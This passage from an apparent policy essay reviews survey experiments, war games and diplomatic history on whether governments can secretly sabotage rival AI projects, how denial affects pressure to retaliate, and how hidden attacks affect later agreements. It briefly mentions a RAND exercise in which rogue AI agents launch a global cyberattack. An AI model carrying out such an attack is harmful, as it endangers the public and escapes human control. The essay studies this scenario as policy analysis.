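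The preference for openness was strongest in the third experiment, where secrecy served no operational purpose. This is relevant to AI because the operational reason for secrecy can disappear, as it did once Iran knew about Stuxnet. Americans might have judged their government's silence after that as harshly as participants judged pointless secrecy. Officials could reply that silence still helped prevent escalation. Myrick did not offer participants that justification, so the experiments cannot show whether voters would accept it.

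Participants did not judge secrecy more harshly when the government used force. They approved less of an intervention when most of the public opposed it, by about 0.3 points at first, but they did not judge its secrecy more harshly. This does not fit the expectation that voters will defend their right to be consulted. However, participants were not told that the government had hidden the operation because of the opposition, and in *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics* people were less accepting of secret talks meant to avoid criticism at home.

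Adding up Myrick's estimates gives the average approval for each combination of secrecy and result.

| Experiment | Open failure | Secret failure | Open success | Secret success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

In every experiment people rated a secret success above an open failure, even when the secrecy had been pointless. But they were close to neutral about secret successes, rating them near the scale's midpoint of 4, and mildly disapproved of secret failures.

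### Approval afterwards and consent beforehand

Myrick suggests that these findings help explain how covert action and democracy coexist, since voters may hold leaders responsible for results more than for how they make policy. That is a reasonable account of elections, but it does not show that voters consent to secret operations. People who approve after a success already know how the operation turned out. Average support for intervening in Panama was 32% before the American invasion in December 1989 and 82.5% after General Manuel Noriega surrendered. The second figure does not show that most Americans had been willing to take the risk.

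Secrecy lowered ratings most when people gave them before knowing the result, and those ratings come closer to consent than ratings given afterward. But real voters could not give such ratings to a secret operation, because they would have to know about it before its result.

If the public forgives secrecy when an operation succeeds, leaders have a reason to hide the operations that fail. A government loses approval for secrecy only when people learn of the operation. Secrecy gives officials a choice they wouldn't have with an open attack. They can reveal the attack if it works and lose a little approval for having hidden it, or stay silent if it fails and avoid the much larger penalty for failure.

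Suppose a government's secret operations succeeded 39% of the time, like the covert attempts at regime change that O'Rourke studied. If voters knew every result and reacted as people did in Myrick's first experiment, their average approval would be about 3.5, on the disapproving side. If the government revealed only its successes, the average would be 4.2. Selective disclosure could therefore turn mild disapproval into mild approval, although these numbers are only an illustration because the two studies covered different kinds of operation.

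Most of the operations O'Rourke studied led to public accusations at the time, so leaders could not always hide their failures. A failed attempt to sabotage an AI model might be easier to hide than a failed coup, because it could leave nothing for a journalist to find. A law requiring governments to publish results after a few years would therefore help voters little unless it covered failed and abandoned operations.

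### How voters learn whether an operation worked

The researchers told participants whether the operation had succeeded, and participants had no reason to doubt them. Real voters would have to rely largely on officials and on journalists whom officials brief. If voters judge sabotage of an AI project by its results, they need a way to learn those results without depending on the people who ordered the sabotage.

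Voters may also trust secret evidence more than it deserves. Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2014), in *The Secrecy Heuristic*, tested whether Americans treat secrecy as a sign of quality. In the first experiment, people gave secret information more weight than public information when making recommendations about foreign political candidates. In the second, people thought documents supposedly from the State Department and the National Security Council were better when the researchers presented them as secret. In the third, people thought more highly of others' decisions when those decisions rested on secret information.

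Trusting evidence more because it is secret has some basis, since intelligence agencies do learn things that outsiders cannot. But this rule of thumb favours a minister who defends an attack on a foreign AI project by referring to classified evidence. Voters may give that evidence extra credit for being secret, even though the secrecy prevents anyone from checking it.

Officials can also release parts of a secret without taking responsibility for them. In two experiments on nationally representative samples, *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) compared messages about covert action from anonymous officials with messages that people could attribute to a source. The anonymous messages could raise support for the operation because people inferred from them that the policy was succeeding. The effect did not depend on the politics of the source or the audience.

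An official could use this effect in an AI race by hinting to a reporter that a rival's new model is late for reasons nobody can discuss. Readers might credit the government with successful sabotage without seeing any evidence. The hint would work just as well if the sabotage had failed and an ordinary engineering problem had delayed the model.

Other leaks can hurt a government. *The Damaging Effect of Leaks*, an experiment with 2,208 people in Switzerland, compared leaks with voluntary and legally compelled disclosure and found that leaks damaged trust. It concerned government communication about scientists, environmental associations and industrial associations, so it is weak evidence about intelligence operations. A leak that officials arrange to reassure the public may have a different effect from one that takes officials by surprise.

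### When concealment costs leaders support

The government in Myrick's stories kept quiet, but real governments often have to answer questions about secret operations and may answer falsely. *Limited Spin* (Maxey 2021) used three survey experiments to study how people react when they discover that a president has misled them about military action. Support for the policy fell whether the president had lied outright or used spin, emphasising some facts to distract from others. It fell less when the action succeeded, but it still fell, so the public is somewhat less forgiving of successful leaders than Myrick's results alone suggest.

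Spin is a likely problem with AI, because officials could praise export controls without mentioning that sabotage might also be slowing Chinese companies. Maxey's results suggest that officials would lose some public support if the sabotage were revealed, although the experiments measured only short-term reactions.

People also differ in how much they mind being lied to. Yarhi-Milo and Ribar (2023), in *Who Punishes Leaders for Lying About the Use of Force?*, found that willingness to punish presidents who lie was widespread. People inclined to manipulate others or to carefully manage the impression they make were much less willing, and some of them did not punish the lie at all.

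People who strongly believe in openness may still accept a secret operation. Carnegie, Kertzer and Yarhi-Milo (2023), in *Democratic Peace and Covert Military Force*, found that even the Americans who valued transparency most weighed it against the benefits they expected from covert action. The experiment concerned secret force against other democracies, which participants found less objectionable than many scholars had assumed. Allied countries with valuable data centres therefore cannot count on American public opinion alone to protect them from covert attack.

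Much may also depend on who is president. Myrick expects people to judge secrecy more harshly when the president is from the other party, though the three experiments did not test this. Maxey found that Republican leaders who care mainly about their party's base have the most room to mislead.

Polls on the intelligence agencies show a similar pattern. Slick, Nguyen and Busby report in *2023-2024 Survey of Public Attitudes on US Intelligence* that in 2024, under President Biden, 85% of Democrats but only 54% of Republicans thought the agencies were effective in helping the president make sound foreign policy. In 2020, under President Trump, the figures were 49% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans. The public sees little of the agencies' work on foreign policy, so Slick and colleagues think people were probably judging the president instead.

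Attitudes to openness followed the party in power less closely. In 2020 two-thirds of Democrats and half of Republicans thought the agencies could share more with the public without becoming less effective, according to the Strauss Center's *ISP Releases Survey on Public Attitudes on US Intelligence for 2020* (2021). By 2024 the Republican figure had risen to 61%, as one would expect with a Democrat in office, but the Democratic figure was still 67%, which suggests that party loyalty isn't the only influence on attitudes to secrecy.

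If a secret attack on an AI project became public, the sharpest criticism would probably come from voters who already opposed the president. That might be enough to make a president lose a close election. But a long rivalry over AI would continue under both parties, and a new president who continued a predecessor's sabotage programme would have less reason to expose it. Each party's voters might then overlook their own party's part in the sabotage.

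### What Americans said about AI in 2026

Officials might take Americans' unease about AI as a sign of how they would judge an attack on a dangerous project. In an Associated Press-NORC poll reported in October 2026, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). The Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gave a nearly identical 63% in February.

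None of this measures consent to a covert conflict. The Associated Press-NORC poll was about the pace of AI development in the United States (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might welcome the sabotage of a Chinese project, but might equally want a treaty or for American companies to slow down first. The published results do not cover whether people would accept a risk of retaliation to delay a rival.

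In the same poll, about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. The same act of sabotage would therefore probably be more popular if a president defended it as a safety measure than as a way to stay ahead.

Opinion can also change when people think about a rival. In a Gallup poll reported in Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), 48% of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39% supported it, but views shifted once people believed another country was working on them. A poll on AI sabotage might find a majority on either side, depending on what respondents were told about China.

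Many Americans seem to care about procedure when pollsters ask about it directly. About three-quarters oppose the president taking military action abroad without congressional approval, according to the Institute for Global Affairs' *What Americans really think about Trump's foreign policy* (2025). This does not necessarily contradict Myrick's results, because people answering such a question do not know how the action will turn out. They are also judging Congress's role, and Myrick never varied whether legislators knew about the operation. Some people may accept not knowing about an operation themselves but still want their representatives to know. If so, closed briefings for the intelligence committees would meet much of the public's demand for accountability.

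The public's uncertainty about who is supposed to supervise the agencies weakens that interpretation. When Slick and colleagues asked in 2024 which institution should be mainly responsible, 28% chose the National Security Council, which is part of the executive branch. Only 22% chose Congress, about as many as chose the agencies' own directors. Voters who do not see oversight as mainly Congress's job may not notice when a president bypasses Congress.

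Confidence in the agencies is otherwise fairly high. In the same survey, 62% called them vital to protecting the nation, and 80% thought they were effective at learning hostile governments' plans. This confidence may lead people to assume that an agency's estimate of a foreign AI project is sound, although such estimates are particularly uncertain.

### What fictional operations leave out

In Myrick's stories, many civilians died but no Americans did. This kept the stories comparable, but it removed the risk that matters most for consent. A secret attack on a rival's AI project could lead to a cyberattack on American hospitals or a strike on a data centre near someone's home. People might be much angrier about the secrecy if it had kept them from preparing. But they might also rally behind the president after a foreign attack, so retaliation would not necessarily turn voters against the operation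 that provoked it.

The fictional operations also had fairly sympathetic aims, such as removing a torturer. Levin and Musgrave (2025) note in *To What End?* that earlier research found the purpose of a military intervention substantially affects public support for it. An attack to stop an imminent catastrophe might therefore get more support than Myrick's interventions, and an attack to protect an American company's lead might get less. Voters would often have to rely on the government to tell them which purpose an attack served.

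Each participant read about only one secret operation, whereas a sabotage campaign could involve years of attacks and denials. Someone who forgives one successful operation might react differently to ten, or to learning that officials had misled Congress about them during a debate on AI policy. Reading about a fictional government's secret is also milder than discovering that one's own government kept one.

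The damage to trust might appear later and on a different subject. If officials had falsely denied sabotaging foreign AI projects, people might not believe them when they truthfully said that an accident at an American AI company was not a foreign attack. Experiments that record immediate reactions to one story cannot detect this loss of trust. Existing research on cyber operations does not detect it either, since studies such as *Responding to Uncertainty* measure how the public in the attacked country would want to respond.

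A new experiment could answer some of these questions fairly cheaply. Researchers could describe a secret attack on a foreign AI project and vary whether the intelligence committees knew beforehand, whether officials said they were hiding it to prevent a war, and whether the rival later damaged American data centres. They could also leave it uncertain whether the attack worked, as it often would be. To measure a lasting fall in trust, they would need to interview the same people over several years, including before and after a real secret came out.

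## Experiments and war games: whether hiding an attack reduces pressure to retaliate

Myrick's experiments measured how Americans judge operations their own government hid. The argument about escalation depends instead on the public in the country under attack, whose anger could push its leaders to retaliate. Carson's theory implies that these people will demand less retaliation if the attacker does not admit what it did. Researchers have tested this by describing attacks on the United States to Americans. The results partly support the theory, but the effect is weaker when the evidence against the attacker is strong, and one experiment found no such effect.

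### Attacks on tankers in the Persian Gulf

Bloch and McManus (2024) provide the fullest test in *Denying the Obvious*. They study open secrets, which they call nominally covert actions, and ask why a government would deny an action when the evidence of its guilt is public.

Participants in Bloch and McManus's three experiments read a fictional news story in which naval vessels attacked American oil tankers in the Persian Gulf and sank two of them. In one version the attacking country's foreign minister claimed responsibility, and in the other the minister denied any involvement. Participants then said how much they supported four responses: public condemnation, economic sanctions, air strikes, and declaring war and invading. The researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning a stronger preference for escalation.

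| Experiment | Participants | Attacker | Evidence in the story | Effect of a denial on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (September 2022) | 954 | Iran | Independent observers said the ships looked Iranian | Nearly 14 points lower |
| 2 (September 2022) | 477 | Qatar | Independent observers said the ships looked Qatari | Lower by about half as much again as in experiment 1 |
| 3 (July 2023) | 492 | Iran | Sailors' accounts, satellite images, foreign intelligence and investigative reporting | Lower by less than a quarter as much as in experiment 1 |

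In the first experiment, a denial cut support for an air strike by 22% and for war by 19%. It cut support for the less dangerous options, condemnation and sanctions, by smaller proportions, which is the pattern a government trying to prevent a war would want.

The third experiment gave participants more proof than the public usually gets in real cases. The effect of a denial on the overall score was statistically significant only at a looser threshold than the usual one. The differences for air strikes and war were small and not significant. The third experiment had about half as many participants as the first, so it was more likely to miss a small effect. Even so, a government that denies an attack after convincing evidence has come out would probably benefit much less than the first experiment suggests.

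Evidence of AI sabotage would seldom be as easy to understand as a photograph of a ship. Bloch and McManus expect denials to be more effective for cyberattacks, because ordinary people must rely on experts to assess the technical evidence. They add that AI can produce persuasive fake evidence, which may lead people to doubt real evidence. If a company announced that a foreign agency had corrupted its training data, a denial might therefore work better than it did for the tankers.

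### Why a denial might calm people

Bloch and McManus tested three explanations. The first is reputation. An open attack can look like a dare that a country cannot ignore without appearing weak, but if the attacker denies responsibility, the country has room to ignore it. They compare this to a professor who bans outside reading in class and can pretend not to notice a student looking at a phone, but not a student holding up a newspaper.

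A denial may also make an attack less insulting, since the attacker has avoided humiliating the victim in public. Finally, it may leave people unsure who was responsible, and they may not want to punish the wrong country.

Bloch and McManus estimated how much each belief contributed using mediation analysis, a statistical method that divides an effect among the steps that might lead to it. In the first experiment, uncertainty accounted for 32% of the fall in support for escalation, reputation for 22% and insult for 10%. When the attacker was Qatar, uncertainty accounted for 60% and reputation for 23%. In the third experiment, uncertainty and reputation still contributed, but insult had no significant effect. These shares are less reliable than the main result because the researchers could randomly assign the denial but not what people believed about it.

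The shares matter because leaders usually know more than the public. A denial creates little doubt for a president who already has good intelligence about who attacked. Reputation and insult together explain about a third of the effect in the first experiment, or between four and five of the 14 points. Bloch and McManus expect these two motives to be at least as strong among leaders as among the public. But they did not test leaders, and a denial might influence leaders mainly by reducing pressure from voters.

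Carson's theory emphasises pressure from hawks. Bloch and McManus checked whether a denial had a different effect on hawks, strong nationalists, or people who distrust the government or the news, and found no consistent differences. This is mildly encouraging for the theory, because a denial that calmed only people who already opposed retaliation would be of little use.

### Why a denial made no difference in Poland

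An earlier experiment reached a different result. *The Limits of Plausible Deniability in Ukraine and Beyond*, by Pischedda and Cheon, describes a survey of 854 US residents in May 2022, three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Participants read about a large explosion at a NATO base in Poland that was sending weapons to Ukraine. President Putin had warned of "unpredictable consequences" if the shipments continued. In the scenario, intelligence agencies and independent analysts thought Russia was probably responsible but did not rule out an accident.

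Participants' support for an air strike on a Russian base in Ukraine, or for war against Russian forces there, showed no statistically significant difference between when Russia claimed the explosion and when it denied it. A denial did make participants less willing to give in to Russia's demand to stop the supply of weapons. Pischedda and Cheon conclude that denying responsibility weakens an attacker's power to coerce without protecting it from escalation.

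The attacker's strength explains the difference between the Polish and Gulf results better than weak evidence of guilt does. The Polish story left open the possibility of an accident, so a denial should have created more doubt there than in the Gulf. Bloch and McManus chose Iran and Qatar partly because Americans could imagine fighting them without unbearable losses. They expect a denial to have less effect when the attacker is as strong as the victim, because many people would then reject military retaliation whether or not the attacker confessed. Russia has nuclear weapons, so support for war may already have been too low for a denial to reduce it much.

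The measures also differed. Pischedda and Cheon asked about two military responses, while Bloch and McManus's main score also included condemnation and sanctions. This cannot fully explain the different results, because Bloch and McManus found that a denial by Iran also reduced support for air strikes and war when they examined each separately. Participants in the Polish experiment had also been following a real war in which Russia was the invader, and Putin's warning in the story gave them a reason to blame Russia.

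China is closer to Russia than to Iran or Qatar in military strength. If that strength would deter many Americans from demanding war even after an open attack, then hiding a Chinese attack on an American AI project would make war only slightly less likely. The hidden attack might still be less dangerous than sinking a tanker, but mostly for reasons other than its secrecy.

Anger may also make a denial less effective. In *Can you have it both ways?*, Pischedda, Cheon and Moller (2024) told participants about a terrorist attack that a foreign armed group had probably carried out but had not claimed. The attack hit either the participants' own country or another one. Participants who read about an attack on their own country were substantially more confident about who had done it, partly because of anger, even though everyone had the same evidence.

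Something similar may have happened in 2019, when unclaimed attacks hit oil tankers in the Gulf of Oman. The United States blamed Iran, but Germany and Japan, both close American allies, said the evidence was insufficient. A denial may therefore be more effective with a victim's allies than with the victim. Anger could also lead engineers, investors and politicians who had lost a very expensive AI model to confidently blame China for an ordinary failure, and a Chinese denial would do little to change their minds.

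### How sure people need to be

In Bloch and McManus's stories, the attacker always either confessed or denied responsibility. A government that has sabotaged an AI project would more likely say nothing, and might never be accused. Hedgecock and Sukin's experiment in *Responding to Uncertainty* is closer to that situation because the suspected country made no statement. They varied whether the attack was cyber or physical, how much damage it did, how long the victim took to discover it, and how certain the victim's government was about who was responsible.

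Late discovery and uncertain attribution both reduced support for retaliation, and their combined effect was larger than that of anything else Hedgecock and Sukin varied. Support for retaliation was high whatever the scale of the attack. Physical attacks that were as hard to notice and trace as cyberattacks also produced weaker demands for revenge. The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider had earlier found that Americans were less willing to retaliate for a cyberattack than for a physical attack with the same effects. Hedgecock and Sukin's results suggest that this is partly because cyberattacks are usually harder to discover and trace.

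If the victim's citizens are less angry about an attack discovered a year later, that is one reason slow, subtle sabotage might be safer than a sudden blackout at a data centre. But the same delay also keeps the attacker's citizens from judging the decision while it still matters.

*Cyberattacks and public opinion* (2024) reports an experiment with 2,025 Americans that measured certainty more finely. In one example, described in Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024), participants compared a cyberattack that intelligence sources were 70% sure came from China with one they were 40% sure came from the United Kingdom, then chose whether to retaliate and against whom. Lower certainty reduced support for retaliation, but less when the suspect was a rival than when it was an ally. This fits Bloch and McManus's finding that a denial from Qatar had a larger effect than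 one from Iran. It also suggests that doubt may protect a Chinese or American operation against the other country less than officials hope.

Americans also reacted fairly mildly to a real break-in. In December 2020 they learned that hackers had entered the networks of government agencies and large companies, partly through SolarWinds software. American officials blamed Russia, which denied it. In a poll of 2,500 Americans described in The National Interest's *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack*, 42% preferred a cyber or physical attack in response, and about the same share preferred sanctions. More than two-thirds wanted to attack when pollsters described a Russian-sponsored group physically stealing personal data.

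SolarWinds resembles the theft of AI secrets more than the sabotage of a model, because the hackers took information and did not try to break anything. The poll also cannot separate the effect of Russia's denial from the effect of the hacking being invisible to most people. Only 48% of participants had seen much news about it. Of these, 39% favoured a cyber response, compared with 27% of people who had seen less. People who follow such news may differ in other ways, but the gap is consistent with publicity increasing the demand for retaliation.

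### What future officers would do

The public does not plan retaliation, so it is useful to know how people with military training respond. In *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, Sukin and Hedgecock (2026) surveyed 735 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, most of them within two years of becoming army officers. The cadets read about an attack on American troops in Somalia that caused four military and eight civilian casualties. The attack was either armed or cyber, and the attacker was the Iranian army, an insurgent group sponsored by Iran, or an insurgent group with no named sponsor.

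Sukin and Hedgecock argue that deniable attacks make escalation more likely but milder. Of the cadets who read about a cyberattack, 40.7% chose a response that counted as escalation, compared with 5.0% of those who read about an armed attack. But cadets were less likely to choose the most severe option, physical force against a state, after a deniable attack. When the Iranian army made the attack, 27% wanted to strike Iran physically, compared with 7% when an Iranian-sponsored group made it, although 71% of the cadets who read about the sponsored group thought its ties to Iran were strong.

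The first part of this argument depends heavily on what counts as escalation. Sukin and Hedgecock counted a response as escalation if it crossed a line, for example by answering a cyberattack with physical force or by striking a state in return for an attack by its insurgents. A lower-level attack therefore leaves more lines to cross. To account for this, they compared the answers with random choices. After a cyberattack by Iranian-sponsored insurgents, 54% of cadets escalated, compared with the 43% expected by chance. After an armed attack by the same group, 9% did, compared with 29% by chance. Part of the pattern is therefore real, but the difference between 40.7% and 5.0% exaggerates it.

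A government that hides a cyberattack on an AI project may be less likely to face physical retaliation, yet about a third of cadets answered a cyberattack with physical force. Officials could be badly wrong to assume that a conflict that starts with cyberattacks will stay limited to them. The cadets mostly cited deterrence to explain their choices. One wrote that more intense reactions "would only bring a harder counterattack".

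The studies vary different things, so their results do not directly contradict one another.

| Study | What the researchers changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Bloch and McManus | Whether Iran or Qatar claimed or denied an attack | Denial reduced support for escalation, but much less when evidence was strong |
| Pischedda and Cheon | Whether Russia claimed or denied an explosion | No significant difference in support for an air strike or war |
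| *Responding to Uncertainty* | Type, damage, timing and certainty of attribution | Late discovery and doubt reduced support for retaliation |
| Sukin and Hedgecock | Who attacked, and whether by cyber or armed means | More cadets escalated after deniable attacks, but fewer chose the most severe response |

### War games about cyberattacks

War games are more realistic than surveys in some ways. Players take the roles of officials, argue with one another and deal with the consequences of earlier moves, whereas a survey participant answers alone in a few minutes. But games are harder to repeat, and small changes in the scenario or the group can affect the outcome.

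Schneider studied war games played by military officers at the US Naval War College. Sukin and Hedgecock report that the officers were cautious about using cyber operations because they feared retaliation. These experienced players therefore did not treat hacking as safe just because it might be hard to trace. This finding is about the attacker's caution and does not show how the victim would have reacted.

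*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), by Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer, reports a later war game in which 580 players faced a crisis between nuclear powers. Some teams had a secret way to hack the rival's nuclear command systems, and some knew that their own systems might be vulnerable. Teams with secret access trusted it too much and planned more aggressive campaigns against the rival's nuclear forces. This was a greater danger than fear of being vulnerable, which did not lead players to use nuclear weapons first. Letting outsiders test secret access risks losing it, so secrecy makes this overconfidence harder to correct. An agency with hidden access to a rival's AI project could make the same mistake.

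Other researchers see cyber operations as a way out of a crisis. Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness have argued that leaders can respond with a cyberattack instead of force, and Benjamin Jensen and Valeriano drew a similar conclusion from simulated crises. The West Point cadets' responses gave this idea little support, since only 12% of them answered an armed attack with a cyber operation. However, the cadets were responding to casualties, and players in a crisis that has not yet killed anyone may find a cyber response more satisfying.

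### Exercises about AI

RAND had completed 52 runs of nine AGI crisis scenarios by October 2025, each lasting about two hours, according to Girven, who works on the project. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of runs in the hundreds.

Two of RAND's scenarios come fairly close to a conflict over AI projects. In one, which Predd and colleagues ran six times, players learned that China had begun a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year. An American company then said it had reached what amounted to AGI and asked the government for help. Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to counter its progress or speed up American work. Those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some advantage to reach an understanding with China. The players also had to decide whether to believe the technical claims, as a real government would need to before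 ordering sabotage.

In the other, which Predd and colleagues ran four times, rogue AI agents launched a global cyberattack. One of the players' main needs was to find out who or what was responsible, because the right international response depended on it. If real officials behaved the same way, a hidden attack might gain its sponsor some time, but it might also lead frightened officials to suspect an innocent country.

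A 2026 exercise by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, used an AI agent to play Beijing in a cyber campaign. Problems arose involving American ports and transport authorities. CSIS's *Red Kraken* judges that the agent imitated Beijing very effectively, and recommends that later exercises vary the warning time, the order of attacks, the cooperation of private companies and the risk of escalation. Such games cost little to repeat, which could help researchers compare hidden attacks with open ones. But even if an agent imitates Chinese strategy convincingly, Chinese leaders might not show the same restraint.

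None of these AI exercises compared a secret attack on an AI project with an acknowledged one, so they are better evidence of what worries American policymakers than of whether hiding an attack reduces pressure to retaliate.

### From tankers to AI projects

A country can replace two lost tankers, but it may fear permanent domination if its AI project falls behind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think preventive war is particularly plausible if a state developing AGI cannot convincingly promise not to dominate others with it. Denying an attack may reduce the victim's wounded pride, but it doesn't make that promise more convincing, so the victim still has a reason to stop its rival from getting ahead.

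Almost all of this evidence concerns Americans reacting to an attack on the United States, so it applies best to a Chinese attack on an American project and much less to an American attack on a Chinese one. Bloch and McManus consider their results most relevant to democracies, whose leaders respond most to public opinion. They think authoritarian leaders may also care about insult and reputation, and cannot always ignore their citizens. But China's government has more control over whether its public hears about an attack. An American official who says that secrecy is needed to keep the Chinese public calm is making a claim that these experiments did not test.

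Participants also faced no consequences for their answers, whereas a real president risks American lives by retaliating and may lose office by doing nothing. Real crises last longer than a survey, so people have time to see new evidence, listen to politicians and change their minds.

### If legislators knew

These experiments varied what the victim's citizens knew, and none of the stories mentioned whether the attacker had informed its own legislature. If the attacker briefed its legislators and the briefing stayed secret, the victim's citizens would see the same evidence and hear the same denial, so the three mechanisms Bloch and McManus tested would work the same way.

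The main threat to the calming effect is a leak. Suppose a denial lowers support for escalation by 14 points, as in the tanker experiment, and briefing the intelligence committees adds a 10% chance of exposure. If exposure wiped out the whole effect, the briefing would reduce it by 1.4 points on average, to 12.6. If exposure worked like the stronger evidence in the third experiment, the average reduction would be a little over one point. The 10% is invented, and points on an opinion scale are not a probability of war. But the example shows that briefing legislators would preserve most of the effect unless they were very likely to leak, while a public announcement would eliminate all 14 points.

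Legislators who learn of a risky operation might persuade the president to cancel it, which would prevent escalation more reliably than any denial, or they might press for a larger attack. If the rival later found out that forty legislators had known, it might see the sabotage as settled national policy rather than the work of one reckless agency, and its citizens might feel more insulted. The rival might also be reassured that somebody outside the executive could object. No experiment has tested these reactions.

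In Bloch and McManus's third experiment, a denial achieved little once the evidence was strong, so officials give up less by admitting an attack to voters after outsiders have convincingly exposed it. American silence about Stuxnet probably did less to restrain Iran after researchers and journalists had examined the attack in detail than it had before the discovery. However, the experiment compared an immediate confession with an immediate denial, and an admission years later might revive an old grievance or pass almost unnoticed.

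The public denial that Bloch and McManus tested also deceives voters at home, even if the government briefs legislators confidentially. Those legislators could not lawfully correct a minister who publicly denied the sabotage. If they later defended the minister's AI policy in a public debate, they would be helping to mislead the people they represent. A government could avoid this by declining to comment, as Israel often does. Bloch and McManus expect silence and ambiguous statements to calm people less than a flat denial, but they tested neither, so nobody knows how much the risk of escalation would rise if a government did not deny the attack.

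## Diplomatic evidence: how hidden hostility affects later agreements

A government that has secretly sabotaged a rival's AI project may later want an agreement with that rival, such as one to cap the computing power used to train AI models, test models before release, or leave each other's data centres alone. Any such agreement would need legitimacy at home, so that legislators approve and fund it and the next government keeps it. It would also need credibility abroad, so that each side expects the other to comply. Past agreements suggest that secrecy can help governments reach a bargain, but that hidden hostile acts make a lasting bargain harder to verify.

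### What an AI agreement would need

Under the American Constitution, two-thirds of the senators voting must consent to a treaty, so a president almost always needs votes from both parties. A president can avoid the Senate by making an executive agreement, but the next president can easily drop it. Either way, an AI agreement would probably need ordinary legislation too, because private companies own the leading American projects. Congress would also have to keep funding inspectors and monitoring equipment.

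Senators cannot judge an AI agreement with China well without knowing how the two countries have treated each other. They may accept weak inspections if they do not know that China has damaged an American model. China's reluctance to say where its data centres are may also look like bad faith to senators who do not know that American agencies have damaged a Chinese model, when it is partly a precaution. Agencies must report secret operations mainly to the intelligence and defence committees, but treaties go to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, so the senators who examine a treaty most closely may know the least about the attacks.

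If the attacks came to light after ratification, opponents could say that the Senate had consented under false pretences. The damage would depend partly on when the attacks took place. Voters might see sabotage that ended years before the talks as a reason to have a treaty, but sabotage that continued during the talks would look like bad faith. Exposure might surprise the two governments much less than their citizens, since officials on both sides may have known all along.

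### Public promises and private assurances

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could reassure countries that fear its AI. To lower the risk of a preventive war, the United States could promise not to threaten other countries' survival even if AI made this easy, but it would be difficult to make the promise believable.

A public promise has some force because breaking it brings audience costs at home and abroad. A state gives up nothing by offering a private assurance, so Patell and Guest call it "cheap talk". They still think private diplomacy is useful, because repeated meetings give rivals some evidence of American aims and a chance to negotiate stronger commitments.

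Patell and Guest doubt that audience costs would be enough to make assurances credible. American voters might not want to punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the United States gained from it. Other governments usually enforce promises by withholding cooperation later, but a country with overwhelming power might no longer need their cooperation. Its intentions could also change with a new president, or as its power grew. Patell and Guest do cite a survey experiment from which Takei concluded that audience costs can make assurances credible, but it did not test stakes this high.

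A promise not to sabotage a rival's AI projects would be easier to believe in one respect, because a leader would usually gain less by breaking it. But the leader could break it in secret and escape punishment. As a made-up example, suppose a leader values a successful act of sabotage at 10 and would lose 30 if the public found out. The leader then has a reason to keep the promise only if the chance of exposure is above one in three. A government that is good at hiding attacks would therefore find it hard to convince anyone that it had stopped.

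Stronger legislative control could make the promise more credible, because somebody outside the executive would know about a breach. Patell and Guest consider covert action a likely way for a president to exploit an AI advantage. They suggest that Congress could set a fixed deadline for late reports and stop presidents from renewing a Gang of Eight restriction after 180 days. It could also extend notice to the armed services and foreign affairs committees when a covert action plausibly amounts to a use of force. That last change would inform some of the senators who handle treaties.

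The effect on rivals would probably be modest. Chinese officials could read the new law but not attend the briefings, and they might expect Congress to be more hostile to China than the president. Patell and Guest warn that new rules for secret programmes involving AI-derived weapons could lead rivals to expect such weapons. Even so, Congress could pass the law without revealing any operation. If stronger oversight reassured China even slightly, it would help to prevent escalation, which is the aim officials usually cite when they argue for weaker oversight.

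### Attacks that set no agreed rule

States can have legal obligations to one another without a treaty. Customary international law forms when states generally follow a practice and believe that the law requires it. Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Why Silence Isn't Always Golden* calls this test stringent because the practice must be widespread and representative. Acts that no government acknowledges are poorly suited to forming customary law.

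Anderson (2015), in *Black Holes and Open Secrets*, describes Alexandra Perina's suggestion that a state may do less damage to a rule of customary law by breaking it covertly than by breaking it openly, because an unacknowledged act sets no precedent. Two governments that had secretly sabotaged each other's AI projects could therefore still sign a treaty banning sabotage without having to retract a public defence of it.

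Perina also argues that unacknowledged acts weaken the law by making people doubt that states feel bound by it. A government that believes its act was lawful but doesn't acknowledge it loses the chance to explain why, and leaves others to shape the rule. In her example, reproduced in Just Security's *The costs of covertness (international law edition)*, some reports attribute a targeted killing in East Africa to the United States, and American officials decline to comment. Other governments cannot tell whether to object, because nobody has taken responsibility or offered a justification.

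In *Publicity in International Lawmaking*, Aronsson-Storrier likewise argues that acts count as state practice only if they are both publicly known and acknowledged. Winter-Levy reports Perina's view that covert acts also cannot show how states interpret their treaty obligations, so the problem could continue after a treaty is signed.

After years of hidden attacks, American and Chinese negotiators might have no agreed rules to build on. They could not use past practice to decide whether stealing a model is tolerable, or whether a data centre that also serves hospitals is off limits. Officials on both sides might also know of attacks that contradicted any rules they wrote down.

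### The missile trade of 1962

The end of the Cuban missile crisis is probably the best case for hiding part of an agreement. In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. The Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, publicly withdrew them in return for an American promise not to invade the island. But on 27 October President Kennedy's brother Robert had secretly told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the United States would also remove its Jupiter nuclear missiles from Turkey.

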